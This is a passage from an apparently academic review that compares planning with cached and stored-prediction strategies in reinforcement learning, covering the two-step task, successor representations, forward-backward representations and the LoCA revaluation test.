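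Akam and colleagues removed this effect with a correction that other researchers had suggested. The usual analysis is a regression that predicts whether the agent will repeat its previous choice from the reward, the transition and their interaction. They added a predictor for whether the previous choice was correct. The interaction then disappeared for the model-free agent but only shrank to about two thirds of its original size for the planner. When reward probabilities drifted instead of swapping in blocks, a yes-or-no predictor was not enough, and they had to use the size of the difference between the two states. The correction needs more data because the new predictor is correlated with the interaction.

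The original task has noisier transitions and rewards, and the effect there is so small that Akam and colleagues do not think it affects the published human studies.

### Using the last reward as a cue

Akam and colleagues also built two agents that the corrected regression still classifies as planners. The simpler one, called reward-as-cue, treats the end of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. It distinguishes four situations, according to whether it was last in green or yellow and whether it got a reward there. In each situation it learns separate values for A and B by ordinary model-free learning, and it ends up with a fixed rule:

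- After a reward in green or no reward in yellow, choose A.
- After a reward in yellow or no reward in green, choose B.

If this agent picks A, lands in yellow by the rare route and wins, it chooses B next, as a planner would. It does so because a reward in yellow has been a good cue for B throughout its training. The rule also keeps working when the good state changes, without any relearning. Akam and colleagues compare the rule to a habit triggered by a cue, which animals learn easily.

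In the reduced task, the rule picks the better option 80% of the time within a block, which gives a reward on about 60% of trials. A plain model-free agent earns slightly less, so an animal or network that starts out model-free can increase its reward by adopting the rule.

### Inferring which state is good

The latent-state agent uses more of its history. It assumes that one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and it tracks the probability that yellow is the better state. If this probability starts at 50%, one reward in yellow raises it to 80%. The agent then lowers it to 79% to allow for the chance that the states have just swapped. A second reward in yellow raises it to 94%. If the next visit to yellow gives no reward, the probability falls to 74%, so the agent still favors yellow, whereas the reward-as-cue agent would switch.

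The latent-state agent chooses by a fixed mapping, usually taking A if green is more likely to be the good state and B if yellow is. It doesn't predict where either option will lead. Its earnings did not differ significantly from the planner's in either version of the task.

| Agent | Trials with a reward, original task | Trials with a reward, reduced task |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 50% | 50% |
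| Plain model-free | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| Reward-as-cue | No significant difference from planner | About 60% |
| Latent-state | No significant difference from planner | No significant difference from planner |
| Planner | 55.7% | 64.9% |

Akam and colleagues call the latent-state representation a form of world model because it captures how rewards work in the task. But it doesn't predict which state each option leads to, and a planner needs that prediction.

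The reason a fixed mapping can do so well is visible in the planner's own arithmetic. Let G and Y be the current values of green and yellow, and let p be the probability of a common transition. The planner compares A and B by calculating

[pG + (1 − p)Y] − [(1 − p)G + pY] = (2p − 1)(G − Y)

With p = 0.8, the planner's difference in value between the two options is 0.6 × (G − Y), so it prefers A whenever green looks better than yellow. An agent that learns G and Y in the same way and follows the rule "A if green is better" will always prefer the same option as the planner. If the planner chooses partly at random, with odds that depend on the difference in value, the other agent can match those odds by multiplying its own G − Y by 0.6. While p stays fixed, no analysis of choices can tell the two agents apart, however many trials it covers.

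### What closer analysis can recover

A lagged regression, which estimates how events several trials ago affect the current choice, distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent from a planner. The reward-as-cue agent's choice depends only on the last trial, while the influence of past trials on a planner's choice fades gradually. The latent-state agent still passes this test, because its probability carries information forward from many trials.

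Researchers can also fit several candidate agents to the same choices and see which one gives those choices the highest likelihood. Akam and colleagues simulated each of their agents for 100,000 trials, and this method identified the correct one every time. It even distinguished the planner from the latent-state agent, although the differences were small, especially in the original task.

This result is useful, but it depends on how the two agents learn about rewards. The planner in the simulations learned a separate value for each state, while the latent-state agent knew that when one state was good, the other was bad. A planner with the same knowledge would form the same beliefs and prefer the same options, so most of the differences that likelihood comparison relies on would disappear.

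It also works only if the true strategy is among the candidates. Akam and colleagues warn that real subjects provide far less data than their simulations, may mix several strategies and are unlikely to match any candidate exactly. The list of candidates is still growing. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of the hybrid model for human choices in which the balance between model-based and model-free values shifts from trial to trial. In this version, values also decay, and a fatigue term tracks recent lapses.

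Cue-based strategies are unlikely to explain the interaction for people in the original experiments, because experimenters told them how the task worked and about 200 trials left them little time to discover the regularities. Akam and colleagues accept that these people used model-based strategies, but they are more doubtful about subjects with long training. After extensive practice, people keep showing the model-based pattern even while doing a demanding second task, which may mean that they have replaced planning with an automatic mapping. A neural network usually gets much more practice than any person or animal.

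### A recurrent network with frozen weights

In meta-reinforcement learning, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a recurrent network on many related tasks until the network can adapt to a new task by changing only its activations. "Model-free" here refers only to the training algorithm.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a network of this kind on a version of the two-step task. The network had 48 hidden units and learned by advantage actor-critic, a model-free method. Each episode had ten trials. Common transitions happened 75% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The more rewarding state was chosen at random for each episode, while the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training. At every step the network received the current state, its last action and its last reward.

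Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes. Its stay probabilities showed the complete model-based pattern, without the general effect of reward seen in people. When they trained it without the reward input, it performed at chance, as expected if it adapts by carrying information about rewards in its activations.

By the usual standards of neuroscience, model-free training had produced model-based behavior. Wang and colleagues noted, however, that the work of Akam and colleagues allowed other interpretations. This caveat is especially important for Wang and colleagues' design because the network only had to learn which of two states was good in each episode, and a single outcome is enough to be 90% sure. Since the transitions never changed, training could store in the weights which option to choose when each state was good.

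The group's follow-up simulations could rule out the reward-as-cue rule but not the latent-state strategy. The latent-state agent and the planner fitted a trained network's choices about equally well, and the small gap closed when the planner was given the information that one state is good when the other is bad.

Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, reached a more definite answer by comparing choice probabilities trial by trial. The networks' probabilities were consistent with the latent-state model but not the model-based one, and they moved closer to the latent-state pattern with further training. The networks' internal activity was grouped by the last second-stage state and its reward, the same information the reward-as-cue agent uses. These results are good evidence about how the networks track rewards, but weaker evidence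 that they never look ahead, because a planner could track rewards in the same way.

The group that built the original network also trained a larger one, with 128 hidden units, on a harder task. The network had to move around a fixed map of 32 states with two actions in each. In every episode, the rewards were shuffled among the states, and the network saw the new arrangement and had five steps to compute before making five moves. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far more than it could meet in training, yet it came close to the best possible score on new ones. It did better than an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward and one that used the successor representation, a stored table of expected future visits to each state. Its predictions of future reward also improved during the five computing steps.

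Neither a rule of the kind that passes the two-step task nor memorized arrangements can explain this performance. The network clearly did useful computation before it acted, but the scores do not show whether that computation included comparing candidate routes.

### Language models as subjects

Psychologists have also given the two-step task to language models as a story. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), the model chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet otherwise, and trades with one of two aliens there for treasure or junk. Binz and Schulz ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each with GPT-3. After a rare transition to the other planet, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice if it found treasure and more likely to repeat it if it found junk. They concluded that GPT-3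 used a deliberate, model-based approach.

A reward-as-cue rule would explain the same two results. Each first choice is the name of a planet, so a model could produce the pattern by naming the planet where it last found treasure, or the other planet if it last found junk. Binz and Schulz suspected that standard psychological tasks might be too easy to reveal much about GPT-3, and they had found that small changes in wording altered its answers to other problems.

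*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychological tasks, including the two-step task. Larger models had higher scores for "model-basedness", and GPT-4 scored well above people. Asking five of the models to reason step by step raised their scores by 65% on average, and asking them to identify the relevant principles first raised them by 119%. The models wrote out their reasoning in these conditions, so the increases are weak evidence about planning in their hidden activations. All the models in both studies are now several generations old.

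In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave simple reinforcement learning problems to Meta's Llama 3 70B and examined its activations. They found features that closely matched temporal difference errors, the prediction errors that model-free learning uses to update its values. Changing these features altered the model's later estimates, so they were part of the computation. A language model can therefore learn from rewards in its prompt by something close to a model-free method, though this doesn't rule out planning on other problems.

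More recent work examines whether a model that predicts human choices must share the mechanism behind them. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. It predicts people's choices in the two-step task well and reproduces the spread of human strategies, from mostly model-free to mostly model-based. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked whether models without that training could do nearly as well if they could retrieve information about the task's rewards.

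Da Pelo and colleagues measured the fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. Tossing a coin scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 4 Maverick 0.54, GPT-5.1 0.55 and the standard hybrid model from psychology 0.61. The comparison is approximate, because they estimated the probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly, while Centaur's came directly from the model. Much of the fit also depended on the retrieved information. Removing the current trial's reward from it raised Llama 4 Maverick's score to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69.

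Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit does not show that a model makes decisions as people do, and systems prepared very differently did come within a few hundredths of Centaur's score. Predicting choices also differs from making them, since a model could learn how often people switch after a rare reward without working out which option is better.

### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggested defeating fixed rules more directly by occasionally swapping the transitions, so that A usually leads to yellow and B to green. After a swap, a reward in green is no longer a reliable cue to choose A. An agent that keeps following the old rule will head for the wrong state, while a planner can update its model and adjust its choices.

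Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues built a task for mice on this principle in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which made a left or right port light up, and then poked the lit port for a chance of water. Both the reward probabilities and the transitions between ports reversed at intervals. Over about 230,000 trials, the 17 mice adapted to both kinds of reversal, somewhat faster when the transitions changed. Mice behaved very differently in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that they use different strategies when a fixed rule is available.

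The reversals also change how planning appears in the data, because a planner now has to learn the transitions as it goes. When it reaches the state it aimed for, it becomes more confident that it chose the right option, so a common transition encourages it to repeat that choice whether or not it gets a reward. The interaction between reward and transition becomes weaker. In the mice, rewards and common transitions both made repeating a choice more likely, but their interaction on the previous trial had no detectable effect. The best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free values with forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, and habits tied to particular movements. The experimenters also recorded and manipulated neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, and found that this region predicts which state an action will lead to and helps mice use the transitions they have observed.

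A neural network could still pass the new task with a learned mapping if its training included reversals. The mapping needs only four cases.

| | A usually leads to green | A usually leads to yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Green is the good state | Choose A | Choose B |
| Yellow is the good state | Choose B | Choose A |

The network would have to infer from recent trials which state is good and where A usually leads. Akam and colleagues noted in 2015 that reversals make a latent-state strategy much more complicated but not impossible. The strategy would be demanding for a mouse, but a recurrent network trained on thousands of reversals has plenty of opportunity to learn it.

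Suppose the network assigns probability g to green being the good state and probability q to A usually leading there. If it treats these as independent, it can multiply (2g − 1) by (2q − 1) and choose A when the result is positive. With g = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the product is 0.6 × −0.4 = −0.24, so it chooses B. A planner with the same probabilities would calculate a value for each action and subtract B's value from A's, which gives a number with the same sign.

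To pass, the network must track where its options currently lead, so reversals provide evidence of a world model, at least in this small task. They provide much less evidence of internal search, because with only two options and one transition to predict, the planner's comparison is simple enough for a single multiplication to replace.

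## Can stored predictions replace search when rewards change?

Stored predictions can replace search for many changes in reward. An agent can store predictions of where it will go separately from the reward at each place, and multiply the two when it has to choose. When a reward changes, every value that depends on it changes at once, without any search. The rules that pass the two-step task work because little in that task changes, whereas stored predictions can handle a very wide range of reward changes. Stored predictions also fail in characteristic ways, and experimenters have looked for those failures in people to test whether they use such predictions.

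### Counting future visits

Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, the best-known scheme of this kind, in 1993. It is a table, M, with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit later. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ if the agent starts in s and follows a given policy, with later visits discounted.

The table comes from adding up future rewards place by place instead of step by step. Let pₜ(s′) be the probability that the agent is in s′ after t steps, and r(s′) the reward there. Then the value of s is

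V(s) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Σₛ′ pₜ(s′) r(s′) = Σₛ′ [Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ pₜ(s′)] r(s′) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

For all states together, this is V = Mr. The policy and the layout affect only M, and the payoffs affect only r.

In the corridor, an agent that always walks to T1 arrives on the tenth step, so its entry for T1 from the start is 0.97⁹, or 0.76. Multiplying this by the reward of 4 gives a value of 3.04, as before. When the agent finds that the reward at T1 is now 1, it changes one number in r, and the value at the start becomes 0.76 without another walk from there.

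The agent can learn M by the method that model-free agents use for values. After a step from s to s′, it moves the row for s toward a new estimate, which is one visit to s′ plus the discounted row for s′. Researchers have often assumed that people learn such predictions this way. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) examined this assumption using reaction times. The main drawback of the method is storage, since a task with 1,000 states needs a million entries instead of 1,000 values.

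### When the table goes stale

The agent's estimate for T1 is now correct, but the agent still walks there. Its table contains predictions for a policy of always heading to T1, and under that policy an agent that stepped toward T2 would turn around and walk back. This detour takes 12 steps in total, and the corresponding entry for T1 is 0.97¹¹, or about 0.72.

| First step from the start | Entry for T1 | Entry for T2 | Value before the change | Value after the change |
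|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward T1 | 0.76 | 0 | 3.04 | 0.76 |
| Toward T2 | 0.72 | 0 | 2.86 | 0.72 |

The agent compares 0.76 with 0.72 and keeps going. It uses the correct reward of 2 for T2, but multiplies it by zero because the old policy never gets there. Even a reward of 1,000 at T2 would make no difference at the start. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same dependence on an old policy in some learned world models.

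The result would be different if the agent had learned its table while wandering at random. A step toward T1 would then have an entry of 0.107 for T1 and 0.065 for T2, and a step toward T2 would have the reverse. Before the change, the steps toward T1 and T2 are worth 0.56 and 0.47, so the agent heads for T1. Afterwards they are worth 0.24 and 0.28, so it turns toward T2. These values are far too low for an agent that walks straight to an exit, but they rank the two directions correctly. Whether an agent with a single table passes the test can therefore depend on how it behaved while learning.

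Changing the layout causes a different problem. If the experimenter closes the passage to T1 and lets the agent discover the barrier from the square beside it, only the row for that square changes. The rows farther back still predict arrival at T1, just as the cached values in a model-free agent would still reflect the old reward.

### Adding a second stored policy

The agent that always headed for T1 can pass the corridor test if it also stores a table for the policy of always heading for T2. For each possible first step, it calculates a value from each table and keeps the higher one.

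| First step, after the change | Value if it then heads to T1 | Value if it then heads to T2 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward T1 | 0.76 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Toward T2 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The agent now compares 1.43 with 1.52 and goes to T2. Researchers call this method generalized policy improvement. If the tables are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, and can be better than all of them because the agent can switch between them along the way. But if the experimenter put a reward in a side room that neither policy enters, both tables would have a zero for that room and the agent would ignore the reward.

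Large problems have too many states for a table. Successor features replace the count of visits to each state with a discounted sum of d features of the states visited, written ψ. If the reward in each state is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w, the value is ψ · w. Two features are enough for the corridor, one marking T1 and one marking T2, and their weights are the two payoffs. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes a version in which the policy also depends on the weights. If training succeeds perfectly, that version gives the best policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

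### Reward, transition and policy revaluation

A single table fails some revaluation tests but not others, which suggests dividing the tests into three kinds. In reward revaluation, payoffs change but the agent's best choices at later states stay the same, so its predicted visits are still right. In transition revaluation, the results of actions change. In policy revaluation, a new payoff changes the best choice at a later state, so the visits predicted under the old policy no longer match where the agent should end up. For an agent that has always headed to T1, the corridor test is a policy revaluation, even though the experimenter changes only a reward.

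In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated all three kinds of revaluation in small mazes. For reward revaluation, the agent explored at random, learned about a new reward by being placed on it repeatedly, and then had to find the shortest path to it from the start. For transition revaluation, the agent met a barrier on its usual route. For policy revaluation, it learned to reach one reward from two starting points, and then a larger reward appeared in a corner that its routes did not pass through.

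They compared several agents. SR-TD learns the table M from experience, as described above. SR-MB learns where each single step leads and uses this to recalculate M before every choice, assuming that it will keep behaving as it has. SR-Dyna stores past steps and replays them between choices, updating its table as if it had taken the best action each time.

| Agent | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
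|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values with one step of lookahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR-TD | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, ample replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full model-based planning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let a failing agent pass. In the policy revaluation, SR-Dyna replayed 10,000 stored steps before the test. When it chooses, it only reads from its table, so to distinguish it from a planner by its choices, the experimenter would have to limit the time for replay.

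These simulations weaken the usual inference from devaluation experiments, because SR-TD would also avoid the lever for a devalued food. Russek and colleagues suggest that SR-TD could underlie much of the behavior that researchers have attributed to model-based learning, but not all of it, because some evidence suggests that animals can solve detour problems.

### Looking for stored predictions in people

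*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that tested whether people show this pattern of failures. In the first, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which opening picture led to more reward. The experimenters then showed them sequences that began at the second picture. In some games they swapped the final rewards, and in others they swapped which final picture followed each second picture. Both swaps reversed the value of the opening pictures, which people did not see again until the final rating.

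A planner with an accurate model would adjust equally well to both swaps, and a model-free learner would adjust to neither. People adjusted to both, but more to a swap of rewards than to a swap of transitions. They also took longer to respond when the transitions had changed.

A possible explanation is that people plan but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding policy revaluation. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two rooms and then among the exits from the chosen room. In the policy condition, a large new reward changed which exit from one of those rooms was best. Participants only had to learn about a reward, so a planner that learns transitions slowly should have done well.

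Policy revaluation was about as hard for people as transition revaluation. The odds that people switched their first choice after a reward revaluation were 2.2 times the odds after a transition revaluation and 1.9 times the odds after a policy revaluation. People switched more in all three conditions than in a control where no switch was needed. Momennejad and colleagues explained the results with a hybrid model that adds values from a successor representation to those from a planner. They treated the sum as a rough stand-in for several possible mechanisms, including replay that corrects the stored predictions between choices.

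A larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It tested 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels, in a virtual bar or apartment, each with ten states and four possible paths. The 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash adapted well when rewards changed. When transitions changed, they switched no more often than in the control condition. But they did as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation, which an ordinary successor representation does not predict.

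Musial and colleagues considered two explanations. People might plan but learn rewards faster than transitions, which the castle experiment seemed to rule out. Or they might store predictions for a random policy, which include some visits to every room and can therefore register a new reward anywhere. The second explanation is plausible because the experiment made each participant try every path once at the beginning. A simplified random-policy model fitted the choices somewhat better than the planner did, with average scores of 141 and 148 respectively on a measure where lower is better. Participants also responded faster after transition changes than after reward changes, which is the opposite of the result in the picture experiment and not what one would expect if people were recalculating routes. But Musial and colleagues devised the random-policy models after seeing the results, and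 they acknowledge that the data cannot conclusively separate the two explanations.

### A policy for every reward

An agent with one stored policy can miss a new reward, and storing more policies soon becomes impractical. Touati and colleagues note that, in principle, one could list every possible reward function to some precision and train the best policy for each. If each of the 19 squares between the corridor's exits could hold one of ten payoffs, the list would have 10¹⁹ entries. An agent using this list would work like the imitator with a lookup table, except that it would look up whole policies.

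Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims for the same result with a compact network. The agent first learns about its environment from experience without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward function, the agent must immediately produce a good policy using elementary computations, with no further learning or planning.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method called forward-backward representations. It trains two networks, F and B. B turns a state into a vector of d numbers. F also returns d numbers, and it takes a state, an action and a third input, z, which is itself a vector of d numbers that specifies a policy. In a slightly later form of the method, training tries to satisfy two equations for every z:

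M_z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

π_z(s) = the action a that makes F(s, a, z) · z largest

M_z gives the expected discounted visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. Given a reward function r, the agent computes one vector,

z_r = Σₛ′ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

and follows the policy π_z with z set to z_r.

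If both equations hold exactly, this policy is optimal. The value of an action is the sum of predicted visits times rewards, which equals F(s, a, z) · z_r by the first equation. When z is z_r, the policy in the second equation maximizes this quantity. The agent therefore always takes the action with the highest true value under its own policy, and a policy with this property cannot be improved.

In the corridor, two dimensions are enough if only the exits can give a reward. B can be scaled so that z is the pair of exit rewards, and F then gives the discounted arrivals at T1 and T2.

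| Payoffs, z | First step | F | F · z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | Toward T1 | (0.76, 0) | 3.04 |
| (4, 2) | Toward T2 | (0.72, 0) | 2.86 |
| (1, 2) | Toward T1 | (0, 0.72) | 1.43 |
| (1, 2) | Toward T2 | (0, 0.76) | 1.52 |

Because z is an input to F, a new reward changes the predicted visits as well as their value. With payoffs of 1 and 2, F predicts that the agent will end up at T2 whichever way it steps first, so the agent passes the policy revaluation test that the single table failed. The training algorithm drew many values of z at random and improved the policy for each, so at the test the agent only has to compute z and evaluate F for the two directions.

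This is the clearest working example of an amortized policy that handles a whole family of reward changes, but it can still fail a revaluation test if it estimates the new reward badly. Touati and Ollivier specify that the agent must average over the state distribution it used in training. If it averaged only over its recent visits near T1, it would leave out T2, set z to a multiple of (1, 0) and walk to T1.

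### How far the guarantee reaches

An optimal policy is guaranteed only if the representations are exact, which requires many dimensions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the number of dimensions, d, must be at least the number of states times the number of actions. This minimum is 38 for the squares of the corridor and infinite for a robot whose position varies continuously. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts forward-backward representations, which can in theory represent any reward function, with successor features, which depend on features fixed in advance. But Touati and colleagues explain that with a finite d, both methods guarantee the best policy only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

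The two-dimensional agent can fail on rewards outside that family. If the experimenter puts a reward in the middle of the corridor, z does not change, because B is zero there. The agent ignores the reward however large it is, so there is no limit to the error in its values. Zheng and colleagues prove that every representation with too few dimensions has errors of this kind for some rewards.

For approximate representations, Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy's return is at most 3εR / (1 − γ) below that of the best policy, where R is the size of the largest reward and ε is the total error in the predicted visits from any starting point. In the corridor after the change, R is 2 and γ is 0.97, so the bound is 200ε. Choosing the wrong exit lowers the return by 0.76, so the bound rules out that mistake only if ε is below 0.0038 visits. Real networks are unlikely to be that accurate in large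 environments, so the evidence that they work comes mainly from experiments.

In tests on 13 simulated control tasks, Touati and colleagues found that forward-backward agents reached 85% of the score of agents trained on the same data with each task's rewards supplied. Later work has identified several weaknesses. According to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on a fixed dataset can cause errors when the networks extrapolate to actions outside it. The method also needs data from good exploration, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reports that agents learn from fewer samples if they explore where their predictions are most uncertain. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that standard agents choose a single best action in each state. This is enough for any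 goal that adds up rewards, but some other goals require acting partly at random.

Zheng and colleagues also question whether training converges. The usual proof of convergence fails because F and the policies depend on each other. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns predicted visits only for the fixed policy that generated the data. For each new reward, it then chooses the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. In small test problems, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller than those of the original method, and across ten control domains it scored 24% higher on average without retraining for each task.

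One-step FB has the same weakness as the single table, since its choices depend on the behavior that produced the data. If the data came from an agent that always headed to T1, one-step FB would compare 0.76 with 0.72 and keep walking to T1. If the data came from random wandering, it would turn toward T2. Its better average score shows that, with varied data, one step of improvement on accurate predictions can work better than full optimization on inaccurate ones.

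### Does such an agent plan?

Researchers working on these methods usually say that their agents do not plan. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the absence of planning in its definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning. Touati and Ollivier also say that their agent does not plan, but they call what it learns "akin to a model of the environment" and compare such an object to a compact store of solutions to every planning problem in that environment. Russek and colleagues hesitate to call even the original successor representation model-free, because its table is a kind of long-run model of transitions.

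This could reasonably be called planning. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions and weighs them by the current rewards. In the last two rows of the forward-backward example, it compares walking straight to T2 with stepping the wrong way before turning back. Generalized policy improvement compares whole stored policies, which is closer still to considering alternatives. Under a definition of planning based on foresight, such as the one Guez and colleagues use, all of these agents could count as planners, at least for changes in reward.

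But none of them forms a new course of action when it chooses. The forward-backward agent evaluates each available action once, as an agent with cached values does, and training has already fixed what it will do afterwards. It also cannot recover the sequence of states from its predictions. An entry of 0.76 for T1 could mean certain arrival on the tenth step or a 76% chance of arrival on the next one. So the agent has predictive knowledge but does no internal search. Generalized policy improvement comes closer to search, but it can only choose among continuations the agent has already stored.

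The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects which tests are informative. Even a broad set of reward changes cannot distinguish a planner from a good forward-backward agent. Closing a passage is a better test because F and B still describe the old layout until the agent retrains them. This test could stop distinguishing the two if engineers trained a network on many layouts and gave it the current one as an input, since the network might then learn stored predictions for each layout. An agent can also pass a transition test without search. SR-MB gets around the barrier by recalculating where its old policy would now lead, without evaluating any other policy.

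## Why do agents that plan with a learned model fail revaluation tests?

An agent that searches through a learned model can still fail a revaluation test if the model is wrong about something that affects the agent's choice, or if the search stops early and relies on old values from that point. Both faults are common in deep reinforcement learning. Several well-known agents with a built-in world model have failed a version of the corridor test, and some of them passed after researchers changed only how the agents stored their experience.

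### The LoCA test

The corridor test is a simplified form of LoCA (Local Change Adaptation), which van Seijen and colleagues designed to work with any reinforcement learning agent. LoCA's two tasks, A and B, match the corridor before and after the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1. A one-way passage near T1 lets the agent in but not out, so an agent that starts beyond it learns about T1 and nothing else. The experiment has three phases:

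1. The agent trains on task A until its model, values and policy stop changing.
2. The task changes to B, and the agent trains only from starting points beyond the one-way passage.
3. The agent trains on task B from starting points that let it explore everywhere.

During the third phase, the experimenter regularly pauses training and starts the agent several times from about halfway between the exits. Let fᵢ be the fraction of these runs that reach T2 within a time limit at the i-th pause, and let Δ be the number of training steps between pauses. The LoCA regret is

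Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

If the experimenter pauses every 500 steps and the agent scores 0, 0.5, 0.8, and 1 from then on, its regret is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) × 500 = 850 steps. An ideal planner changes its route before the third phase begins, so its regret is 0.

Van Seijen and colleagues wrote that this measure can "uniquely identify" model-based behavior, even in an agent that represents its world poorly or learns slowly. They also remarked that different processes can produce similar behavior. These claims are consistent only if "model-based behavior" describes what an agent does rather than how it does it. A forward-backward agent with accurate predictions could also have a regret of 0 without doing any search.

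A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that a clearly model-based agent could adapt slowly because it has a low learning rate, which might suit a very noisy environment. The same reviewer suggested that a model-free agent might adapt very fast by memorizing action sequences and their returns. That example is less convincing, since such an agent would probably still need to walk from the middle to T1 once before its behavior changed. Another reviewer said the paper's ideal planner ignores research on people, who look only a few steps ahead and may have the wrong model of a task. A third objected that an agent could adapt quickly to nearly optimal behavior and still have a large regret, and that the test environments were very simple.

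### Results in a small grid

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the measure in a grid of 25 by 4 squares, where agents could store everything in tables. Their strongest planner learned a model of the grid and used value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state from the model. A weaker planner learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state at each step. They compared these planners with a version of Sarsa, a model-free method, that passes each correction back over many squares.

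The experimenters slowed some agents' learning by cutting the learning rate to a tenth. They gave others a poor representation by adding an irrelevant random variable to the state, so these agents had to learn about each square several times. The table gives regrets, in thousands of training steps, for agents that started on task B and for agents that went through all three phases.

| Agent | Regret without earlier phases | LoCA regret |
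|---|---|---|
| Full value iteration | 7.29 | 0 |
| Full value iteration, a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0 |
| Full value iteration, 5 times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| One value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| One value update per step, 10 times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Sarsa, twice as many states | 56.80 | 26.30 |

Full value iteration has a LoCA regret of 0 even when the agent learned its model slowly. One reviewer noted that this only means the second phase was long enough for the model to catch up. In the corridor, a planner that moves its estimate of T1's reward a fifth of the way toward each new result needs five visits before the estimate drops below 2 and the planner prefers T2. A planner with a tenth of that learning rate needs 55. If the experimenter ended the second phase after 20 visits, the slower planner would fail even though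 it plans just as well.

The agent that makes one value update per step also learns a model, but its regret with a poor representation is about the same as Sarsa's with a good representation. The two regret values are therefore not enough to tell which agent learned a model.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested models that predict several steps ahead. A five-step model takes a state and an action and predicts where the agent will be five steps later, assuming that it behaves as usual after that action. Without the earlier phases, the agent with a five-step model had lower regret (34.51) than the one with a one-step model (42.98). In the full LoCA test, regret instead rose with the number of steps, from 1.68 for the one-step model to 24.87 for the two-step model and 34.77 for the five-step model. The five-step agent's regret was about the same as without the earlier phases, so training on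 task A had not helped it.

In the corridor, the five-step model of an agent that has always headed to T1 predicts that a first step toward T1 will bring the agent five squares closer to T1. It predicts that a first step toward T2 will bring the agent three squares closer to T1, because the agent would turn round and take four steps back. The model therefore has no prediction in which the agent ends up closer to T2. A successor representation learned under a single policy has the same weakness.

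### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero learns a model and runs a tree search on it before every move. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. A learned policy, called the policy prior, guides the search toward promising actions, and a learned value function scores the positions where the search stops.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They put T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom, where the car had to be almost at rest. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero adapted much faster than Sarsa but, unlike an ideal planner, still needed new experience from the rest of the environment.

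Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulated sequences per move made little difference. Changing a setting that makes the search try actions the policy prior does not favor had a larger effect. Regret was 5.93 with this setting at 0.1, 2.24 at 0.2, and 4.35 at 0.4. From 0.6 upward, MuZero no longer learned the right policy.

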